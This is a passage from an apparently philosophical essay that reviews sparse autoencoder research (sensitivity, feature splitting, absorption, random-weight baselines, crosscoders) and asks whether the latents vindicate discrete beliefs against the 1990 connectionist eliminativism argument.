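The inputs that activate a latent don't show which similar inputs fail to activate it. To measure a latent's sensitivity, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short passages that activate it, had a language model write ten similar passages, and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent. They did not give the model a description of the latent, because a bad description could make a reliable latent look insensitive.

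They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Most latents scored well. But of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The new passages might not have expressed the intended meaning, so annotators compared 62 that failed to activate their latent with the original passages, without knowing where each came from. The annotators rated 79% of these failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

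Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, a trend Tian and colleagues found in seven autoencoder designs. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of a million. These averages cover only fairly common latents that a short passage can activate. That requirement excluded 79% of the latents in the widest dictionaries, and the sensitivity of the excluded latents is unknown.

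A latent with low sensitivity may still have one meaning, but that meaning must be narrower than its label. If a latent labelled "hotels" fires on only some mentions of hotels, the network may still be using the concept of a hotel when the latent is inactive. This matters for the 1990 argument, which depends on distinguishing the representations that took part in an episode from those that did not.

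Zhang and Wang found that the usual tests of meaning can also be too easy. Suppose a latent fires for both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates could get a perfect score by predicting that the latent never fires. In their own test, a language model is given the explanation and has to rank three inputs that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They checked the test on 80 artificial latents, pairing each correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and moderate inputs. The correct explanation scored higher all 80 times, compared with at most 22 times on tests that measure only whether a latent fires.

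Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, focusing on dominant latents, those with the largest average share of the total activation. The language model ordered the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs did not show it, so it is weak support for their claim that dominant latents are systematically less monosemantic. The overall accuracy is more informative. Explanations predict a latent's behaviour far better than chance but far from perfectly. The errors do not show that a third of latents have several meanings, because vague explanations, mistakes by the language model and differences in activation strength unrelated to meaning would also lower the score.

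### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on the same activations and found that broad latents divide as the dictionary grows, which they call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 had three base64 latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

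At least some of these divisions reflect differences in what the model predicts next. Because of how the model tokenizes text, a single digit in base64 is never followed by another digit, and the latent for digits promotes digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters does. Similarly, the smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes general words such as "theorem", and a larger one has a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

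Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would recover, and that smaller dictionaries represent roughly the same content less specifically. On this view, choosing a dictionary size is like choosing the scale of a map, and it is harmless for a feature to split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. But they also saw latents merge as the dictionary grew, which a change of scale alone would not explain.

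Absorption is a more serious problem. It happens when a general latent stops firing on some instances because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a latent for women's names that becomes a latent for women's names except Lily. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of a direction for women's names and a perpendicular direction for whatever is special to Lily, each at strength 1. Using a latent for each adds 2 to the penalty, leaving aside the constant λ. A single latent that points along the sum adds only √2, or about 1.41. The general latent must then not fire on "Lily", since otherwise the reconstruction would include the direction for women's names twice. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity,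 in which a latent for mathematics, for example, fails to fire when one for algebra does.

In composition, a larger dictionary replaces latents for separate properties with latents for their combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, there would be 200 separate latents but 10,000 combinations, so only a wide dictionary has room for a latent for each combination.

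Latents for combinations lower the sparsity penalty. In the earlier example of three features spaced evenly around a circle, a single latent for *f*₁ and *f*₂ together cost 1 instead of 2. In general, if two directions overlap by *c*, their sum has length

√(2 + 2*c*),

which is less than 2 unless the directions coincide. So when two features often occur together at similar strengths, the penalty favours a latent for the pair, whatever the angle between them. If their strengths vary independently, a single latent can't reproduce both, and the advantage shrinks.

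Latents for pairs also overcome the limit of the one-step encoder, which could not produce the correct codes in that example. Adding latents for all three pairs gives six directions, 60° apart. If each latent doubles its dot product with the activations, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, exactly one latent fires, at strength 1, for each single feature and each pair. This dictionary reconstructs every such case perfectly and as sparsely as possible. But no latent fires whenever *f*₁ is present, because the latent for *f*₁ stops firing when *f*₂ or *f*₃ is also present. A dictionary can therefore do very well on its training objective and still lack a unit for a feature that the network represents.

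Zhang and Wang describe another pattern, sharding, in which several latents write almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations where neither was active made the same next token more likely, by similar amounts. The two latents therefore have different meanings if meaning depends on what activates them, but much the same meaning if it depends on their effects. Neither answer is obviously wrong, since common sense links a belief's content to both its typical causes and its typical effects.

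### Whether one dictionary is the right one

Splitting and composition would matter less if the list of features became stable at some dictionary width. Leask and colleagues tested whether it does. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries for the model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

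To test completeness, the researchers copied latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the latent duplicates something already there and can be swapped for its counterpart. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

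Smaller dictionaries left out some of what larger ones captured, rather than just representing it more coarsely. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these 657 fires on "make sure". On inputs that activate it, error was higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Leask and colleagues also cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. The error for GPT-2 kept falling up to the largest dictionary, so no width tested closed the gaps.

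Leask and colleagues tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked out the latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from smaller ones.

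The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Some of the parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. California may often come up when people write about Android, but it isn't part of what "Android" means. Related concepts tend to have similar directions, so a few directions could probably approximate another even if its concept had no parts.

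Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two models and no very large dictionaries. Their results make it unlikely that simply widening the dictionary will find such units, and they recommend choosing a width to suit the task.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the ideal that Zhang and Wang propose, in which latents and concepts correspond one to one. They derive five criteria for such a dictionary: the latents should cover every concept, no two should be duplicates, each should have one meaning, all should be in use, and only a few should be active at once. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has to leave out or combine some concepts, and one with too many ends up with dead or duplicate latents. This ideal assumes that a layer has some appropriate number of concepts, but nobody knows that number, and the splitting results provide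 no evidence that one exists.

In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka autoencoders, a redesign that partly fixes absorption and composition. As Grindrod explains, the latents are divided into groups, say five. The first group has to reconstruct the activations by itself, then the first two together, and so on. Because some reconstructions exclude the later groups, a latent for women's names in the first group has to activate on "Lily" even if a later group has a latent for that name. Grindrod reports that the design counteracts both problems.

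The Matryoshka design does not remove the other problems. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity still falls as Matryoshka dictionaries get wider. In Zhang and Wang's test, the dominant latents in these dictionaries scored 4 points below the rest, a larger gap than the average. The groups are also not cleanly ranked from general to specific. Grindrod sampled 25 latents from one such dictionary and found that the group meant to be most general included one for error handling in a certain kind of program compilation, while the last group included one for the word "the". The researcher also chooses the number and size of the groups, so the design offers several levels of detail at once without showing that any of them belongs to the network.

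### Parts of a vector and parts of a meaning

Even a perfect dictionary might not show what meanings consist of. Grindrod considers a view he calls feature composition, on which a model represents a word's meaning as a combination of features. The meaning of "king", for example, might consist of masculine, royal and leader. One argument for this view is that an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations by adding latents together, so the latents must be the parts.

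Grindrod replies by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of paper, with each sheet cut into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and one could rebuild many words by combining them. But the columns are parts of the printed shapes and carry no information about what the words mean. Similarly, pieces that can be combined to rebuild an activation pattern are not necessarily units of meaning.

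The argument is sound, but it only shows that reconstruction is not enough. Unlike strips of paper, latents respond to inputs that people can describe, and they tend to promote tokens that fit the description. Grindrod accepts that this interpretability counts in favour of feature composition. His main argument against feature composition comes from examining the latents themselves.

Grindrod's example is the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator speaks of growing grim about the mouth. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, only four latents contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow" and is at 45% of its maximum. The other three are weaker and respond to contexts that predict "me" or "myself" (15%), words ending in "-ing" (12%), and verbs that involve the body (8%). Together the four describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the "grow"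 latent already has the meaning to be analysed, and the other three add grammar and context, not simpler ideas from which the idea of growing could be built. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, and he notes that most words activate more latents, including some that are hard to see as part of the meaning.

A random sample of latents from a Gemma dictionary includes latents for salt, roofs, sports injuries, legal citations and a keyword in computer code. These do not look like a list of basic meanings. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has far more units than the language has words, and nothing pushes it to find a small set of basic ones.

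Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful units on a par with words, not parts of them. This fits his wider view, a form of holism, that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. In a language model, the relevant relation is closeness in meaning, so "king" gets its meaning from being near "queen" and "prince". Two models with different numbers of dimensions can capture the same meaning if the word has the same neighbours in both. On this view, latents are additional units in the same system of relations.

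Ramsey, Stich and Garon required units that can be present or absent separately, and the nodes of a holistic web could meet that requirement. They did not require units to have their meanings independently, since they allowed that Henry's belief about the keys depends on a background of other beliefs. Holism denies that units have their meanings independently, so it may not help the eliminativist.

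The web does need a definite number of nodes, and Grindrod sees a difficulty there. A third direction lies between any two, so if every direction counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many features. He answers that not every direction has a meaning. Nobody expects to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between the neighbouring latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. This is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but less so for latents that come from splitting. A "the" for statistics could easily lie between "the" in mathematics and "the" in machine learning. Any one dictionary has a finite list of latents, but dictionaries of different widths have different lists, and the intuition that some directions are meaningless does not determine which list is correct.

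### The grain of human concepts

The lack of a single correct level of detail would count against sparse features only if the concepts in ordinary beliefs had one, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers whom Ramsey and colleagues expected to defend beliefs against connectionism, spent much of his career arguing that most concepts have no definitions. As Grindrod recounts, Fodor pointed out that centuries of attempts to define concepts had produced few successes beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", and that there is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then combine them. He also asked what would remain of "red" without "coloured", since the remainder would have to pick out only red things, and it is hard to see how it could do that without already including colour.

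Fodor took this to be a problem for definitions, not for concepts or beliefs. If he was right, we should not require latents to be atomic in the sense of Leask and colleagues. Being able to approximate the Einstein latent with latents for scientists and famous people would not count against it, just as being able to describe Einstein as a famous scientist does not count against the concept of Einstein. Henry can lose his belief about the keys whether or not his concept of a refrigerator breaks down into simpler ones.

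People can think of the same thing as a spaniel, a dog or an animal, and there is no fact about which level of detail is right. Dictionaries of different widths likewise describe the same activations at different levels of detail, so this variation proves little about whether their features are discrete units.

Two differences between people and dictionaries matter more. A person who learns to recognise spaniels still counts them as dogs, but the sparsity penalty can cause a specific latent to fire in place of a general one. A person whose concept of a woman's name excluded Lily would be making a mistake, and a dictionary with absorption contains a unit with that gap. This is a defect in latents as stand-ins for human concepts, though results from Matryoshka autoencoders suggest that better training can reduce it.

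The other difference is that the level at which a person thinks on a given occasion presumably depends on facts about the person, such as what they can tell apart and what they go on to infer. With a dictionary, the level depends partly on the width and penalty a researcher has chosen. Suppose a network processes a blue square. The latent for blue is active in the dictionary with six latents, but the dictionary with nine has only a latent for blue squares. An eliminativist could say that there is then no fact about whether a representation of blue took part, just as there was none in Network A.

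A dictionary with separate latents for blue and square can describe the same vector as a dictionary with one latent for blue squares. If the network represents colour and shape as separate directions, the direction for blue contributes to that vector whichever dictionary is used. One description could still be better, depending on how the rest of the network uses the vector. If later layers respond in the same way to blue things of any shape, the latent for blue matches a distinction that the network uses. If they respond only to blue squares, the combined latent is the better candidate, even though its concept is less elementary.

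## Whether the units belong to the network or to the method

Each of the sixteen sentences in Network A's training set produces its own pattern of activation in the four hidden units. A dictionary with sixteen latents, one for each pattern, would rebuild every pattern exactly with only one latent active at a time, and no code can be sparser than that. Each latent would also have a propositional meaning, since one would fire only for "Dogs have fur" and another only for "Fish have gills". An ordinary one-step encoder could compute these latents, provided that no pattern is a weighted average of the others.

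The dictionary is only a list of states that Network A has been in, and one could make a similar list for the weather, so it doesn't show that the network had sixteen discrete beliefs all along. The dictionary also works poorly on new cases. Network A correctly accepts "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set, but the dictionary has no latent for that sentence and would generally reconstruct its pattern badly.

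A smaller dictionary does better. Because the input code has separate units for the animal and the property, the sum that hidden unit *j* computes, before squeezing it, splits into three parts:

*b*ⱼ + (the animal's contribution) + (the property's contribution).

Three latents for the animals and seven for the properties are therefore enough to rebuild these sums exactly for all 21 combinations, including the five outside the training set. Two latents are active for each combination. This code generalises, but the sparsity penalty tends to favour a single latent for each combination, as it did with the blue square. A more serious problem is that the code follows from the layout of the inputs, so it would exist even if the weights were random and the network had learned nothing about dogs or fur.

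A dictionary can thus be sparse and meaningful without showing anything about what a network has learned. Better evidence would be that its latents apply to new inputs, that another run of the method finds the same latents, and that the network uses the distinctions they mark.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations so that they could compare the learned dictionaries with the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four current autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of total and active latents.

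When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than on each input, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the features the others missed could be found.

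Real features differ greatly in how common they are. In a second test, the rarest feature appeared about once in 300,000 inputs and the most common about once in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is worrying for anyone looking for stored beliefs, because most of what a person knows is seldom relevant. A feature for kangaroos should be sparse enough for the theory of recovery to apply, but these autoencoders tend to miss features that rare.

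Defenders of the method can reply that the test is harder than it looks. The compressed-sensing formula, again without its constant, gives a minimum of about 101 dimensions for 3,200 features with 20 active at once, and the test provided 100. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions at each layer, and would need only about 980 if it had 73,728 features with 160 active at once. But Korznikov and colleagues chose those last two figures as settings for a dictionary, and nobody knows how many features the model has.

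In the tests on real models, the researchers restricted how parts of the autoencoders could train and compared their scores with those of normal autoencoders. Most of the results come from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values, and only the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and the direction it wrote. In a "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8.

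The soft-frozen autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%. To measure interpretability, one copy of a language model described a latent, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen latents and 90% for normal ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested whether changing latents could edit a fact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language of Parisians. On this test, the soft-frozen autoencoders matched or beat the normal ones.

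However, the soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can stay close to its starting point and still align with a real feature far better than a random direction would.

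The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse. They explained 58% of the variance with random dictionary directions and 60% with random encoder weights. On the editing test, random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. Training the directions therefore helps, but the frozen versions still did well on some tests. When the researchers used the single best latent to classify texts by topic, sentiment and the like, random directions did as well as learned ones at one level of sparsity, with an accuracy of 0.70. About 30% of the latents with random encoder weights had descriptions that predicted their activation more than 70% of the time.

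Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a human category by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, and that seems right. The results greatly weaken the inference from "people can interpret this latent" to "the network has a unit for this", but they do not show that the learned latents are arbitrary.

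### Different starting points

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one component of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared across initializations. They found the same effect in three models and several autoencoder designs, though ReLU autoencoders shared more latents than TopK ones. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

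The soft-frozen results suggest one reason for this. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the reconstruction error levels off early in training, while the dictionary directions are still near their random starting points. If a large random dictionary needs only small adjustments to work well, dictionaries that start from different random points will end up as different solutions.

Alternatively, both dictionaries may be correct but incomplete. If the model has many more features than a dictionary has latents, each run may find a different selection. If each dictionary were a random sample from one pool of equally good features, a 30% overlap would imply a pool of about 440,000 features. But features are presumably not equally good, so two runs should agree at least on those that reduce the error most. In the artificial test, the autoencoders did favour the most common features.

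Suppose that, in the Clouseau example, one dictionary has a latent for closed hotels that is active when he makes his inference, and another dictionary of the same network has no such latent. There may still be a fact about which knowledge he used, but neither dictionary alone would be enough to establish it. Researchers already had to choose a dictionary's width, which affects which latents exist. The starting point of training affects this too, and nobody chooses it for a reason.

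Still, 30% of 131,000 latents is about 39,000. Ramsey, Stich and Garon held that no part of their networks represents one thing rather than another, so a large set of units that different runs agree on would be important even if the rest were artefacts. Repeated runs can find such a set, but they cannot show that the network uses it, because the same structure in the data could lead every run to the same latents.

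### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. Automated interpretability scores and the usual measures of reconstruction were similar to those for trained models across several model sizes and layers. A model with random weights can't have learned any concepts, so something other than learned concepts must have made those latents interpretable.

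The latents found in random networks probably come from the text, which is already sparse because most words are absent from most passages. A language model turns each token into a vector, and random layers mix these vectors, but similar inputs stay somewhat similar. An autoencoder can therefore find latents for particular words or phrases even in a network that does nothing useful with them. Network A's ten latents for animals and properties are a small example of this.

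However, the latents can differ despite the similar scores. In an informal experiment, researchers randomised the weights of a small model, Pythia-70M. The most interesting latents responded to single tokens, such as "man", while most of the others fired on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When they kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else, the best latents responded to a few closely related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Latents from the trained model looked much better.

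This is a good reply for abstract latents. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to its name. Nothing in a network with random weights would make its activations for the two similar, so the similarity must come from training. The reply is much weaker for a latent that fires on one word, and an average interpretability score does not distinguish the two kinds of latent. Researchers who want to attribute a latent to the network should therefore check that it disappears when the weights are random.

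### What the dictionaries leave out

Even a dictionary that passed all these tests would leave part of the activations unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula applied to the original activations could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length, so the error is not just random noise. Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly.

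The predictable half is encouraging for defenders of sparse features, because it may contain features that better dictionaries would find. The other half is harder to explain. The researchers found signs that it contains fewer undiscovered features, but the model still uses it, since it accounts for a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions when reconstructions replace the real activations.

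Some of what dictionaries describe badly may not consist of single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If day *k* lies at the angle

360° × *k*/7,

adding *n* days amounts to turning through another *n* sevenths of the circle. The researchers altered the position on the circle in two models while the models answered questions about which day comes a certain number of days after another. The answers changed in the way one would expect if the models were using the circle for the calculation.

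A dictionary with seven latents could reconstruct all seven days of the week. But if the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The angles between the directions encode the order of the days, and a list of latents leaves those angles out. A better description would treat the plane containing the circle as a single two-dimensional feature.

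That is a problem for the usual definition of a feature but much less of one for discreteness, because the 1990 argument requires separable parts, and a plane can be as separable as a line. The circle raises a different problem for discreteness. If a model computes that Tuesday follows Monday by rotating a seventh of the way around the circle, it computes that Friday follows Thursday by the same operation. Removing one of these pieces of knowledge without damaging the other may then be impossible, however well the circle is separated from everything else in the model.

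### The strong feature hypothesis

Several of these problems come from assuming more about features than the evidence supports. Many experiments support the claim that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that everything a network represents is such a direction, that each direction has a simple meaning of its own, and that the network's whole computation consists of interactions between these directions. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would catalogue everything a network represents.

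A part of a computation can be discrete without representing anything in the world. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter. Listing the inputs that accompany each of the counter's values would not explain it, because it keeps track of a stage in the program. If language models contain such variables, an autoencoder might find them, but researchers would still discard them as uninterpretable. Even if the parts are discrete, this is a reason to doubt that each one has a meaning that can be given without describing the rest of the system.

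The meaning of a latent may also depend on its role in a particular computation. In small language models, some latents help make a verb agree with its noun, and in those sentences they act as detectors of singular or plural. A label based on the inputs that activate these latents most strongly would be narrower and would be misleading about their role in agreement.

The deepest objection is that a system can have knowledge that no particular state in it represents, which Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations and the first move led to better positions on average. Some state in the program presumably represents the decision, but no state need represent the reason, which is spread over the whole search. Similarly, a network could move its knights correctly because of many small mechanisms,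 none of which represents the rule.

If much human knowledge were like this, the eliminativist would be right about that knowledge even if sparse features were real. But common sense does not clearly require every belief to have its own state. People readily say that someone believes there are no kangaroos on the Moon, even if that person has never considered it. Common sense more strongly requires a separate state for beliefs used in particular inferences, such as Clouseau's belief about the hotel. A network might represent some of its knowledge explicitly and the rest tacitly, in which case the 1990 argument would succeed for one part of memory and fail for another.

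### Giraffes

An autoencoder may also make the opposite error and find a unit where the network has none. This could happen in a hypothetical network that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the word "giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length. Its later layers draw whatever animal the numbers describe. They do not use the concept of a giraffe, and given the right numbers they would draw a unicorn, even if the training data had included no unicorns.

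Now suppose researchers train an autoencoder on the later layers while users ask for a thousand kinds of animal. The individual animals are sparse because each drawing shows only one, while the fifty properties, such as size and tail length, apply to every drawing. The penalty therefore favours latents for giraffes and elephants, and perhaps for fat giraffes if the dictionary is large enough. These latents would be accurate detectors and easy to interpret, but they would correspond to categories in the requests rather than the variables the network uses to draw.

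The blue square was a milder case of this problem, because the two features the dictionary combined were each sparse. Here the network's own variables are active too often for a sparse dictionary to find them. Human concepts may often be like this too. "Large" and "furry" are useful because they can combine with so many other concepts, so they are active much of the time.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that a variable that is dense within one task can be sparse over all the text a language model processes. The drawing network does only one thing, but a language model does many, and only a few of them on any given passage. An animal's height may matter throughout a conversation about drawing, but it has no role in a passage of Latin or a computer program. The dictionary's limited size also favors latents for properties, since fifty of them leave more room for other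 tasks than a thousand latents for animals. This saving in space may outweigh the sparsity penalty.

Whether it outweighs the penalty will vary from case to case, and interpretability scores would not settle the question, since "giraffe" is at least as easy to interpret as "length of tail". A better test is to try changing one variable alone. If researchers can lengthen the neck in the drawing without changing anything else, the network represents neck length as a variable. If they can only swap one whole animal for another, there is a stronger case that the giraffe latent is a unit of the network itself.

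### Kinds that different networks share

Even if some latents belong to the network in which researchers find them, to count as beliefs they would also have to be of kinds that different believers share. Ramsey and colleagues denied that networks like A and B have any projectable features in common, or at least any "describable in the language of connectionist theory".

The answer depends largely on which terms connectionist theory includes. A theory that describes only individual units and weights treats equivalent networks as different. Network A's four hidden units, for example, can be arranged in 24 orders. If their connections move with them, the tables of weights look different but give the same answer to every sentence. Any sensible theory would ignore the order of the units, so it already needs more abstract terms. Goldsmith (1998) argues that connectionism's theoretical terms are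 more abstract descriptions of a network's functional properties, and were never nodes and connections. Egan makes a related point by analogy with quantum physics, which does not vindicate the common-sense view of middle-sized objects but leads nobody to conclude that objects such as tables don't exist.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed cluster analysis as a source of such descriptions. It groups a network's inputs by how similar their hidden patterns are. The standard example is NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. Versions of NETtalk that started from different random weights ended up with different weights but grouped the sounds in much the same way, with vowels apart from consonants, a similarity that was not apparent from their weights.

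The example does not quite meet the 1990 challenge. The versions of NETtalk had the same design and training data, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with networks that had learned partly different things. Cluster analysis also groups passing activations, which they had already rejected as candidates for beliefs. Stich raises another difficulty in his review of Clark, with whom he and Ted Warfield debated the matter further. A network's hidden patterns change gradually during training, so if a pattern of activation represents something, it is unclear when it starts to do so, or whether it does so to a greater degree as the network improves. Stich also asks when such a network would count as misrepresenting something, which an account of shared beliefs must explain because beliefs can be false.

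In 1995, Smolensky defended the view that connectionist psychology does have projectable predicates, and that belief can be one of them. A network with no hidden units shows what a predicate about weights might look like. If the output unit uses the standard squeezing function, its output exceeds 0.9 for "Dogs have fur" exactly when

*b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ > ln 9 ≈ 2.2,

where the *x*ᵢ are the code for that sentence. All the networks that accept the sentence have weights on the same side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. Hidden units would make the boundary curved, but there would still be one. The networks that store "Dogs have fur" therefore do have a property in common, and one can state it in terms of weights and biases.

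An eliminativist can answer that this property only restates the fact that the networks give the right output. A network that accepts every sentence has the property too, and few people would say that such a network believes that dogs have fur. To be projectable, the property would have to support predictions about what else the networks do, and it supports a few. Networks that accept "Dogs have fur" will tend to accept "Dogs have paws", because the two sentences share most of their active inputs. But this tendency comes from how the modellers chose to encode the sentences, and it would lead the networks to accept false sentences that share as many inputs just as readily.

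In his 1994 reply to Forster and Saidel, Ramsey, who co-wrote the 1990 argument, rejected their network as a counterexample to the claim about causes. But he said he was more inclined to agree with them about projectability, and he revised the original account. He thus found the claim that networks share nothing the hardest part of the argument to defend.

Clark takes a more radical view in *Dealing in Futures*, arguing that people with the same belief need not share any internal state. On his view, saying what people believe means describing a large set of skills and likely responses, which many separate mechanisms may produce. He cites patients with brain damage who lose surprisingly narrow abilities, which suggests that recognising a face or an object depends on parts we would never guess from everyday psychology. He grants that a network would fit ordinary talk of belief very well if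 a region of its activation space were reserved for the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, but he thinks it unrealistic to expect single networks to have regions for such familiar contents.

If Clark is right, shared beliefs do not require shared features, but beliefs may no longer be causes in any simple sense. Stich reports that Clark accepts this, and raises the case of a robot that looks up each response in an enormous table. The robot might have all the right skills, but its inner workings would resemble the dictionary with one latent for every state. Clark excludes the robot by requiring that believers be able to notice their own mistakes and have conscious experiences. Stich doubts that his cat could notice its own mistakes, but his family would not accept that the cat has no beliefs.

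### Features in more than one model

Researchers can use sparse features to test directly whether networks have anything in common. Bricken and colleagues applied autoencoders to two one-layer language models trained from different random starting points. Latents from one model were mostly similar to latents from the other, and more similar to them than to their own model's neurons. This is evidence against the claim that separately trained networks form a chaotic set, at least when they share the same design and kind of data.

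Other methods are designed to find shared features. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several image-recognition models from those of any one of them. A crosscoder also uses one set of latents, each with a separate dictionary direction for every model or layer. When comparing two models, researchers count a latent as shared if its direction is sizeable in both, and as exclusive to one if its direction in the other is close to zero.

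Like ordinary autoencoders, these methods raise the question of whether the units belong to the network or to the method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare a language model with a version trained further as a chat assistant. They found that the usual sparsity penalty could make a latent look exclusive to the chat model when the original model also represented the concept. A design based on TopK reduced this problem considerably. The opposite error is also possible, because models that process the same text could appear to share features that exist only in the text. Comparisons with untrained networks can help check for this. In early informal tests, dictionaries from a trained model and a randomised copy of it were much less alike than two dictionaries from the same trained model.

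On balance, separately trained models probably have many features in common. But the features in these studies are mostly concepts, such as a script, an object or a kind of text, and networks can share concepts without sharing beliefs. Suppose we train a second copy of Network A with every answer reversed, so that it rejects "Dogs have fur" and accepts "Fish have fleas". Both copies use the same input code, so the same ten labels for animals and properties fit both. They share every concept but disagree about all sixteen sentences. To find a shared belief, researchers would need to look for something present in the networks that accept a proposition such as "Dogs have fur" and absent from those that reject it, even when both kinds of network represent dogs and fur equally well.

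## Whether single units cause particular inferences

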